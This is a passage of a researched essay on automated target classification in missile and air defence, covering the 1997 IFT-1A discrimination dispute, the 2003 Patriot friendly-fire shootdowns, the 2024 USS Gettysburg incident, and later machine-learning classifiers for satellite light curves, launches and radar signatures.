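Each object appeared to the sensor as a point of light, and the sensor measured its brightness in two infrared bands. TRW's software reduced each signal to a few numbers, called features. In *Technical Discussion of the Misinterpreted Results of the IFT-1A Experiment*, Postol identifies the two that mattered as the brightness and the ratio between the bands.

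The software also needed reference data, the values to expect from each object, in advance. According to Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, TRW's engineers started from what they knew about each object and simulated its signal 1,000 times, varying the details they were unsure of. They summarised the resulting cluster by its average and spread, and could draw it as an ellipse. An object whose features fell near the centre of the warhead's ellipse, and away from the other objects' ellipses, was probably the warhead. The software ranked all the objects this way.

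TRW's exact formula is not public, but a standard measure of the distance between an object's features x and the expected average μ is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ describes the spread of the cluster. With a single feature, d is simply the number of standard deviations between the two.

Suppose the software uses an expected brightness of 10 units for a warhead, with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 units for a small balloon, with a standard deviation of 1. An object that measures 9 is half a standard deviation from the warhead's average and five from the balloon's, so the software ranks it as a likely warhead. If the attacker coats the warhead so that it measures 5, it is 2.5 standard deviations from the warhead's average and only one from the balloon's, so the software classifies it as a balloon. This happens because the expected values for the warhead are wrong, even though the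 sensor measured its brightness correctly.

### What the contractors reported

In two reports in August 1997, Boeing and TRW said that the software had distinguished the warhead from the decoys. In the second, they called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent", but also described several faults. The sensor had not cooled properly, and noise from its power supply often looked like objects. False detections were more than 200 times Boeing's limit. GAO noted that so many could overwhelm automatic tracking software. TRW's tracker was not ready, and a Boeing engineer followed the real objects by hand.

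Boeing defended the word "excellent" by saying it knew of no other sensor that could have produced useful data at those temperatures. Utah State University experts hired by GAO found that the warmth had shortened the detection distance by only about 7 per cent. They blamed the power supply for most of the false detections. They did not assess discrimination, which depends on accurate brightness measurements, and Lincoln Laboratory had found large errors in those measurements.

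The contractors later put other problems in writing. In December 1997 they told officials that the software had sharply raised the rank of one object just before the objects began to leave the sensor's view. If that happened in an intercept test, the software might choose the wrong target. TRW changed the model that generated its expected values, and the software then selected the warhead.

In April 1998 the contractors disclosed that their reported success was based on about a third of the recorded signals, 17 seconds out of roughly 54. They had left out most of the early signals because the sensor's temperature was still fluctuating and because gaps in the data would have made the software drop its tracks and start again. Boeing said the last signals were blurred because the sensor was flying past the objects, which would not happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for them. GAO could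 not confirm that all the excluded signals were unusable. It found that the contractors had informed the project office of the main problems in their reports, taken together, but that words such as "excellent" could mislead.

### Schwartz's lawsuit and two reviews

Schwartz's complaint began before the flight. TRW hired her in September 1995, and she helped evaluate an addition to its software, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor. A Kalman filter predicts each reading and corrects its estimate when the reading arrives. TRW hoped to use one to extract more features from a noisy signal. In February 1996 Schwartz reported that the filter could not do this for various objects an enemy might release, and demanded that TRW tell the Pentagon. TRW fired her the next month. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf.

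TRW removed the filter that October, saying that the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it. The filter was therefore not used in the flight, but Schwartz widened her lawsuit to cover the basic software and the test reports. Her best support came from Nichols Research, a contractor that advised the missile-defence office. In 1996 Nichols found that the filter worked only if it had a great deal of prior information about the signal. Nichols later learned that its copy of the filter differed from TRW's. After correcting the copy, it got good results against simple threats, but it still expected the filter to perform worse if the defence could not describe the target precisely.

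Nichols also ran TRW's basic software on 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45. But Nichols did not test the software on the flight data, and a Pentagon criminal investigator doubted that Nichols was independent enough. The missile-defence office therefore turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing group of advisers from government-funded research centres. Two of the five scientists the team assigned came from Lincoln Laboratory.

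The team reported in January 1999 that the software was well designed and worked properly, and that the team's own results on the flight data matched TRW's. But the team had started from the 17 seconds of signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, and had built its expected values from 200 of TRW's simulations. GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim. GAO lacked the resources to repeat the analysis and would not vouch for the claim either.

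The Justice Department relied mainly on these two reviews when it decided in March 1999 not to join the lawsuit. The court dismissed the case in 2003, partly because the Pentagon had withheld classified documents as state secrets.

### Postol's accusation and the 2007 investigation

Postol obtained a censored draft of the team's report and wrote to the White House in May 2000, alleging fraud. His best argument was that the software depended on features an attacker can control. An object's brightness changes as it turns, and a different surface coating changes both its brightness and the ratio between the bands. He believed the warhead had ranked first only because it happened to be the brightest object during the seconds the analysts chose.

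He also argued that no flicker pattern in the signals was unique to the warhead. He cited Lincoln Laboratory graphs in which nearly all warheads, spent stages and other hardware flickered between about 0.5 and 5 times a second. The rates in Silberman's simulations also fell within this range. Silberman could still use the rates to tell apart objects whose motion he had specified, but a defence that did not know how the objects moved could not rely on flicker rate alone.

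MIT began an inquiry in 2002 because it runs Lincoln Laboratory. The inquiry left six questions open and recommended a full investigation, but the Missile Defense Agency would not give MIT's investigators access to classified documents. The Pentagon eventually appointed Brendan Godfrey, director of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, to investigate. He and an adviser interviewed 49 people. Godfrey cleared the two Lincoln scientists of misconduct and rejected or could not substantiate the main charges of manipulation.

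| Allegation | What Godfrey found |
|---|---|
| Analysts restarted the calculation when the wrong objects were ahead | The ranking changed abruptly because a second feature became available |
| The signals contained no oscillation | The warhead's signal did oscillate, but this was not obvious in the censored graphs that Postol had |
| Someone removed a balloon that looked like the warhead | The missing object was a small, faint decoy, and the revised report included it |
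| The contractors changed the expected values to fit the flight data | One change corrected a scaling error. The explanation for another was plausible, but only repeating the simulations could confirm it |
| The contractors used only favourable data | About seven more seconds were usable. The warhead still ranked first in them, but one decoy was gaining on it |

Godfrey criticised the Lincoln scientists for leaving the sensor's faults out of their report, and he thought they were generous in saying that the software worked properly. He judged that officials and contractors made "overly broad" claims when they said the flight had demonstrated discrimination.

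The Pentagon had commissioned his investigation into a review of its own programme, and his instructions did not cover misconduct by the contractors or whether missile defence works. A member of GAO's team later accused GAO of suppressing evidence against the contractors, which GAO denied. The FBI had found no criminal fraud and called the disagreement about discrimination a scientific dispute.

The evidence supports a narrow version of the contractors' claim. During the 17 seconds they analysed, the software eventually ranked the warhead first, and an outside team obtained the same result from the processed signals. None of the reviews repeated the whole analysis from the raw recording with its own set of expected values.

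### How much the software knew in advance

TRW's software identified an object by comparing it with a prediction, so the method depended on advance knowledge. In all 48 of Nichols's simulations, the software had perfect information about the features the warhead and decoys would display. Nichols also used only the simple threats that the Pentagon expected from "nations of concern" before 2010. The 1997 flight had a more complicated set of objects, which supports TRW's case, but the engineers knew what those objects were.

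The Phase One team called the software "fragile" because its performance could fall sharply if the expected values did not closely match the signals. Good values required accurate information about the objects, the sensor's viewing angle and the timing of the encounter. GAO gives no figure for how fast performance would fall as this information became less accurate, so the public evidence does not show how large an error the software could tolerate.

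Godfrey found that the contractors had used data from the flight itself in their simulations, including the actual cloud cover and the recorded changes in the sensor's temperature. He considered this reasonable in an experiment, since they had disclosed it. But designers must finalize a kill vehicle's expected values before it meets the objects. The 1997 result therefore shows that someone who already had a good description of everything in view could pick out the warhead from the signals.

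It is up to intelligence agencies to judge whether the United States would have such a description of an enemy's missile. Although the criminal investigator asked the Phase One team to examine this too, the missile-defence office thought the question concerned the whole defence system and was outside the team's task. The review established that the software depended on advance knowledge, but did not assess how likely the defence was to have it.

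In July 2000, with a television crew present, a balloon decoy failed to inflate properly during an intercept test. Ronald Kadish, who directed the missile-defence programme, said that the decoy was "not going to look exactly like what we expected" and that this was a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so the test did not show how the decoy would have affected it.

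### Decoys in later tests

Wright's *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019), a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the objects in later tests. Many of its brightness figures come from the 1997 data.

| Years | Objects with the warhead | Brightness compared with the warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 (three tests) | 2.2-metre balloon, upper stage | Balloon about six times as bright, stage about three times |
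| 2001 (two tests) | 1.7-metre balloon, upper stage | Balloon more than three times as bright, stage about three times |
| 2002 (two tests) | 1.7-metre balloon, two 0.6-metre balloons, upper stage | Small balloons a third to a half as bright, the others several times brighter |
| 2006–2007 (two tests) | No decoys | – |
| 2014 (one test) | Two decoys, upper stage | No figures published |
| 2017 (one test) | One decoy, upper stage | Decoy much dimmer, stage much brighter |

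In the other seven tests up to 2018, either the balloons or the interceptor failed. The kill vehicles received descriptions of the objects in advance. A kill vehicle could easily ignore balloons that were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, even though adding more balloons made a test look harder. In a 2001 test, the objects seem to have lined up so that they all stayed in the sensor's view until late in the approach. Wright thinks the planners arranged this, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

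Postol suspected that officials had dropped the small balloons from early tests because the balloons might fool the sensor. Wright's figures make that less likely, since the small balloons looked much dimmer than the warhead and testers used them again in 2002. GAO says the programme manager reduced the number of decoys after an independent panel recommended it. Other objects from the 1997 flight would have been harder to reject as decoys. In Postol's account, a medium-sized balloon and a lightweight rigid replica ranked above the warhead in the first seconds of the analysis. Wright lists no rigid replicas in the tests from 1999 to 2002.

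Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, told a House committee in 2008 that the Missile Defense Agency had used no decoys or countermeasures for five years. In Via Satellite's *MDA Lists Allegations Against Missile Defense Systems And Gives Response To Criticism* (2008), the agency stressed that the Pentagon's test office had approved its plan. It said that it needed time to analyse each flight and could manage only two intercept tests a year, and that ground tests and simulations added to the evidence. According to Wright, the agency left decoys out of the 2006 and 2007 tests because it was firing the targets and interceptors from new locations.

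Starting with simpler tests is a reasonable way to develop a weapon, because an interceptor that cannot hit a lone warhead will not hit one among decoys. The agency then planned decoys for four tests between 2008 and 2013, but each time either the decoys or the interceptor failed. After 2002, no interceptor hit a warhead accompanied by working decoys until a test in 2014. The agency rated the task of telling the warhead from the decoys in that test as close to the minimum difficulty.

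### Outside judgements since then

The latest major independent assessment is the American Physical Society's 2025 study. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the study panel does not expect the present midcourse system to become reliable within 15 years against more than the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles, mainly because the system is vulnerable to countermeasures and difficult to expand affordably. *The "Golden Dome"*, a later talk to the society, also describes the system as not yet proven against a realistic threat, but it draws on the same study and adds little independent evidence.

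The Missile Defense Agency had disputed an earlier edition of the 2025 study, which called reliable defence against even a small number of relatively unsophisticated missiles "a daunting challenge", according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The 2025 panel included Coyle, a longstanding critic, but also scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore, two government nuclear-weapons laboratories. The Pentagon's test office likewise credits GMD with a capability only against simple countermeasures. The public evidence that it could handle harder ones consists of analysis and simulation.

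### Choosing a target after launch

TRW wrote its software to run on the kill vehicle's computer and choose the target. When critics asked why the Phase One team had ignored the last seconds of data, the Lincoln scientists answered that the software would have chosen its target by then.

The choice has to come early because the vehicle can do little to correct it. Wright considers an advanced design that can accelerate sideways at 4 g, or about 39 metres per second squared. In the last second before impact, it could move

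s = ½ × 39 × 1² ≈ 20 metres.

The objects may be hundreds of metres or even kilometres apart. The vehicle therefore has to choose while they are still points of light.

In the 1997 experiment, an engineer tracked the objects by hand and analysts had weeks to examine the ranking. In a real interception, the people in charge decide whether to launch and how many interceptors to use, but nobody approves the object that each kill vehicle selects. GAO and Godfrey describe this arrangement without explaining it, but the likely reason is lack of time, as with Resch's and Silberman's designs. The critics argued that the software would choose badly, but they did not object to the lack of human approval.

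People influence the choice of target before launch. Intelligence analysts describe the enemy's warheads and decoys, and engineers turn those descriptions into expected values and rules for ranking the objects. If the descriptions are wrong, all the kill vehicles programmed from them could select the same decoy.

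## Patriot in 2003: a classifier allowed to lead to firing

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, classification software was used in decisions to fire while many friendly aircraft were flying. The software was part of Patriot, a mobile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably stopped them all. They also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

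### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates a group of batteries. The battery's computer tracks and classifies objects. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised system. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

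*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against ballistic missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot late in that decade, and one of the contractor's engineers told him that the designers had adapted Safeguard's logic. Once somebody gave Safeguard permission to engage, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where a computer has more opportunities to mistake one object for another.

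Early studies, including Hawley's, suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tracks. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because engaging Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles involved too many steps in too little time for an operator to control each step. Hawley mentions several reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the crews hit no friendly aircraft, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

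### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry, which shared information with American investigators. (It dates the loss to 22 March, using Greenwich time.)

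Patriot's computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The computer recognised such missiles partly by how fast, how high and in what direction they flew, and partly by signs such as the lack of a friendly identification signal. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A jet descending towards its airfield met them, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. In Weiner and Rocklin's terms, the threshold was low. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

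An identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have caught the mistake. In such a system, a ground station sends a signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies. The battery sent an encrypted signal, Mode 4, and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had found it working before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, and the lack of a reply then counted as evidence that the Tornado was a missile.

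The crew had about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had received little training on Iraq's particular weapons or on spotting false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it when its path changed.

It is not entirely clear how much control the computer had over the shot. The board writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley blames both losses on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the crew could have prevented the launch, but their training discouraged them from doing so.

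The battery was also isolated, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked access to the wider air picture, and having it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without close contact with headquarters. The planners who wrote the return routes had not allowed for the areas that Patriot missiles could reach. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

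### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April this precaution failed. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. Hawley believes that the seeker searched for the missile, found nothing, and picked up a nearby F/A-18. The pilot died. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in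 Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

The classification rule mattered less here than it had with the Tornado. The software could apply its criteria correctly to a false track and still be wrong, as with the simulated attack on NORAD's screens in 1979. IFF also offered little protection, because a false track returns no reply and neither does a real ballistic missile.

The battery's crew did not separately decide to shoot at an aircraft, and Hawley doubts that they knew they had engaged one. The order from headquarters was the decisive step. Commanders had put a person between the classifier and the launch, but that person changed the state of the launchers without anyone having to confirm the target. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board judged the evidence with hindsight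 and the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley had warned about automatic mode for a decade, so the losses fit an argument he was already making. He also worked on the Army's response to them. The Defense Science Board (2005), an outside panel that advises the Pentagon, came to a similar view of how crews used the system. It found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software, but cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

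### Eleven engagements and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine interceptions, and the panel considered the ninth a probable success. The Iraqi missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, though their short range made them harder to engage.

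The coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units in the region, and its aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two errors look worse when measured against the number of fire units than against the number of sorties.

| Denominator | Number | Rate of error |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units | Millions | 1 in a million or lower |

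All three rates are compatible because enemy missiles were so rare. If the defence engages every one of M enemy missiles, and each of N friendly flights has a probability p of drawing fire by mistake, the expected share of engagements that are mistaken is roughly

Np / (Np + M).

In Iraq, Np was 2 and M was 9, so the share was 18 per cent. With 900 enemy missiles and the same number of friendly flights, it would be 0.2 per cent. The software would have made just as many mistakes, but a commander facing 900 missiles might accept them. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that the automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

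The panel counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile system. It also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly across the force. The same problem had appeared in many exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Data links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were too weak to make up for the IFF failures.

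### Crews who could overrule the computer

Operators nominally supervised the system. American rules required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than having somebody at the console. After 1991 the Army had reduced Patriot operators' training and the experience level of its crews. The remaining training relied on set drills, and soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

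Even a better-trained crew would have found the work difficult. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has watched the computer classify tracks correctly for weeks has little practice in overruling it, and may no longer be following the wider situation when it makes a mistake. Hawley concludes that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

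The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring specific permission for each shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. Iraq launched no more missiles for Patriot to engage, so the restriction was never tested against one. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

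Other changes dealt with the causes more directly. The Army added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the computer's classification. The Defense Science Board called for working IFF, better links with other systems, and software and displays that gave operators more control. The British commander who reviewed the board of inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to show every kind of failure.

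Hawley thought the Army had improved but not enough. It had not substantially lengthened its training, and operators still made similar mistakes in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In a similar accident two decades later, people misidentified the aircraft themselves. Late on 21 December 2024 (Greenwich time), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one aircraft after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The second missed another by about 100 feet. The ship also tracked a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

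Gettysburg's Aegis combat system combines information from radar, data links and IFF. The ship's screens showed the aircraft as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired such missiles and drones at the ships that night, and the captain decided to fire. According to published accounts, the display, unlike Patriot's computer in Kuwait, did not identify the aircraft as a specific threat.

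Equipment faults had removed much of the evidence that might have corrected him. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's redacted investigation, which found that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently and that the ship had repeatedly lost Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had restricted its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had just taken over without knowing that the IFF was malfunctioning. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. A crew with those beliefs would think that an aircraft that did not identify itself was probably hostile.

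The investigators nevertheless blamed the captain most. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watchstanders across the group of ships had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. By contrast, early coverage in Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi attacks left sailors only seconds to decide.

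People elsewhere in the force also failed to intervene. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. The Navy had also cut the group's planned ten-day exercise to two days because it lacked a refuelling ship.

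Equipment played a part in the shooting. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis after the incident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) does not mention the equipment and attributes the shooting to poor joint training, poor cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge the decision. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, though the same article lists the IFF and radar faults. The Navy also introduced 15 training measures.

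The investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Human decision-making did not prevent a misclassification in this case, because Gettysburg's crew itself put the wrong label on a track marked "unknown". The Patriot crew in Kuwait had accepted a wrong label from software. In both cases IFF gave no reply and links to other units were poor. NORAD's officers had rejected the false attack of 1979 by checking separate data from the satellites and radars, but neither crew had such a clear check.

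Two accidents are not enough to determine whether people or software make such mistakes more often, because the comparison also requires knowing how many times each correctly held fire. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times by December 2024, but that figure does not show how many friendly aircraft the ships' crews had correctly spared.

### Why short-range defence got more automation

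Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board wanted to abolish automatic fire, and their documented reason is lack of time. Patriot's crew had about a minute to respond to a supposed anti-radiation missile, and a large attack would require many such decisions at once. Operators who insisted on checking every target could let missiles through, so Hawley considers too little trust in the computer dangerous too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx close-defence gun for ships among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. Officers assessing a possible nuclear attack were also short of time, but against ICBMs they could usually wait for radar to confirm a satellite's report.

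A mistaken defensive shot also does less harm than a mistaken nuclear retaliation. It wastes an interceptor if the sky is empty, and can kill people if aircraft are nearby, as it did in 2003. This probably partly explains why armed forces accepted more automation in short-range defence, though neither the British board's summary nor the Defense Science Board's includes this comparison.

Patriot's history complicates that explanation, since its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built for nuclear war. Hawley writes that Safeguard's users could tolerate a very high risk of error because nuclear missiles would already be arriving. A person would have decided to begin the defence, and the computer would then have chosen and engaged the targets. Patriot's crews used similar logic over Iraq, where most objects in the sky were friendly.

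## Machine learning on satellites, debris and missile signatures since 2015

Patriot's computer mistook the Tornado for a missile because it followed very broad criteria that programmers had written. Over the past decade, researchers have mostly worked on software that learns its criteria from labelled examples, as Resch's network did in the 1990s. Their published tests use three kinds of data: the changing brightness of satellites and debris, the paths of rockets during launch, and the radar signatures of warheads and decoys. Anyone with a suitable telescope can collect the brightness data. Measurements of real warheads and decoys seldom become public, so the research closest to missile defence depends most on simulation.

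### Satellites and debris as points of light

Even through a telescope, most satellites look like points of light. As a satellite turns, it reflects more or less sunlight towards the observer. Astronomers call a graph of its brightness over time a light curve. For an object made of flat, matt surfaces, the brightness is roughly proportional to

B(t) = (1 / r²) Σ ρ_i A_i cos θ_i(t) cos φ_i(t),

where r is the distance to the telescope, A_i is the area of surface i and ρ_i is the share of light it reflects. The angles θ_i and φ_i give the directions of the Sun and the telescope, measured from the perpendicular to the surface. The sum covers only surfaces that the Sun lights and the telescope can see.

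An empty rocket stage 10 metres long and 4 metres wide, tumbling end over end, presents 40 square metres side-on and about 13 end-on. If brightness depended only on area, the stage would look about three times as bright from the side. It turns its side to the telescope twice in each rotation, so a brightness curve that repeats every ten seconds suggests a rotation of 20 seconds. A satellite's flat solar panels tend to produce brief flashes instead, and an irregular fragment gives uneven peaks. But different objects can produce the same curve. A stage with half the area and twice the reflectivity would look identical, because brightness depends on the product of the two.

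Real curves are hard to obtain, and hard to label because the characteristics of many objects in orbit are unknown. *Development of a High Fidelity Simulator* (2020) therefore describes a plan to train a network on simulated curves and then adjust it on a small set of real ones, a method called transfer learning. This works only if the simulated curves contain the features that matter in the real ones.

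Many of these classifiers are convolutional networks, which look for local patterns. The network slides a short row of weights along the readings and at each position calculates

y_t = f(w₁x_{t−1} + w₂x_t + w₃x_{t+1} + b),

where the x's are neighbouring readings, b is a constant and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. With weights of −1, 2 and −1 and b at zero, steady readings of 1, 1, 1 give 0, while a flash of 1, 4, 1 gives 6. The network detects the flash wherever it occurs because the same weights cover the whole curve. Training sets the weights, and further layers combine the results into larger patterns. A recurrent network instead takes the readings in order and carries forward a running summary of what came before.

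Linares and Furfaro were among the first to apply deep convolutional networks to light curves. *LCDC* (2025), a paper on light-curve analysis, cites two studies they wrote with Reddy, one of which added transfer learning from a physical model.

The clearest published score on real debris comes from Graz in Austria, where a satellite laser-ranging group has been building a catalogue of light curves since 2015. *Machine learning-based classification for Single Photon Space Debris Light Curves* (2024) compares a convolutional network with three older methods on three tasks: recognising individual objects, families such as Russia's GLONASS navigation satellites, and general types such as rocket bodies. The highest accuracy for any method on any task was 90.7 per cent. Using software to reduce each curve to a set of features first gave better results than the alternatives. However, recognising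 an object already in the catalogue is easier than classifying a new one.

Researchers have had trouble comparing such results because they test on different data. *RoBo6* (Kyselica, Šilha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard set of real light curves from six kinds of rocket body: the Chinese CZ-3B, the European Ariane 5, the Japanese H-2A, and the American Atlas 5 Centaur, Delta 4 and Falcon 9. Astroconformer, a network that can compare readings far apart in the curve, performed best. A classifier trained only on this set has no label for a satellite or a fragment.

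Two studies from 2026 estimate an object's motion or shape instead of giving it a label. In *Attitude Estimation of Falcon 9 Rocket Body Based on Photometric Characteristics*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) work out which way a rocket body is pointing. Their program calculates the light curve that each trial orientation would produce and looks for the orientation whose curve best matches the observed one. They criticise earlier methods for depending on models of particular targets, and report that theirs also worked well on a separate database. *3D Shape Recovery of Human-Made Space Objects from Light Curves* (2026), a project with US Air Force funding, aims to reconstruct an object's shape, using image-denoising software to favour plausible shapes.

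These classifiers are advisory, and mistakes usually cost little. An astronomer who doubts a label can observe the object again on a later pass.

### Identifying a rocket as it climbs

There is much less time to classify a launch. *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* (Dichter, 2021) describes a program, funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, that uses a short stretch of a rocket's altitude and speed data to identify its manufacturer and whether the flight is suborbital, bound for low Earth orbit or going higher. Dichter took the data from three manufacturers' public webcasts of 122 launches. The paper calls the three destinations "target regimes", but they don't indicate where a missile would land.

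The program compares a new track with every launch in its database by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time until two tracks line up as well as possible. The distance between tracks X and Y is then

d(X, Y) = (1 / P) Σ ‖x_n − y_m‖²,

where the sum runs over the P pairs of readings that the best alignment matches. Suppose the new rocket's readings are 1, 2, 3 and a recorded one's are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. Compared second by second they differ, but after warping the distance is zero. The program then lets the three most similar launches vote, with extra weight for rare classes. Warping helps when two similar rockets burn at different rates. It also discards some of the timing that might distinguish a fast-burning solid-fuel missile from a slower one.

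In each of 100,000 trials, Dichter removed one launch from the database and gave the program up to 30 seconds of data from that launch's first five minutes. The program was wrong about 12 per cent of the time on both questions.

| Class | Launches | Correct after one reading | Correct after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer A | 8 | 98% | 100% |
| Manufacturer B | 14 | 71% | 87% |
| Manufacturer C | 100 | 79% | 91% |
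| Suborbital | 9 | 98% | 100% |
| Low Earth orbit | 80 | 92% | 95% |
| Higher orbits and beyond | 33 | 60% | 73% |

The near-perfect score on suborbital flights rests on nine launches that manufacturers chose to broadcast. ICBMs are also suborbital, but they may not climb the same way, so the score may not carry over to missile warning. Dichter attributes many of the errors to the small database. A launch on an unusual path has no close match, so the program relies on less similar ones, and a missile that the defence has never seen would pose the same problem. Dichter planned to fill the gaps with simulated launches, and cites a 2014 neural network that used simulated flight data to sort five types of ballistic missile.

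### Wobbling cones and tumbling debris

Once the engines stop, a classifier has to rely on the objects themselves. A warhead that spins for stability usually wobbles a little around its direction of travel, as a top does, while debris tumbles. ROME used the frequency shifts that such motion causes to locate reflecting points on a vehicle. A part moving towards or away from the radar at speed v shifts its echo by

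f = 2v / λ,

where λ is the radar's wavelength. Engineers call the pattern of these small shifts over time the micro-Doppler signature. The newer studies usually turn the signature into an image and train a convolutional network on it.

Suppose a warhead's nose is 1.5 metres from its centre of mass and circles once a second at an angle of 8 degrees to the direction of travel. The nose moves at 2π × 1.5 × sin 8°, or about 1.3 metres per second. A radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength would measure a Doppler shift of up to 87 hertz either way. If a piece of debris of the same size tumbled end over end once a second, its ends would move at 9.4 metres per second and produce a shift of up to 628 hertz.

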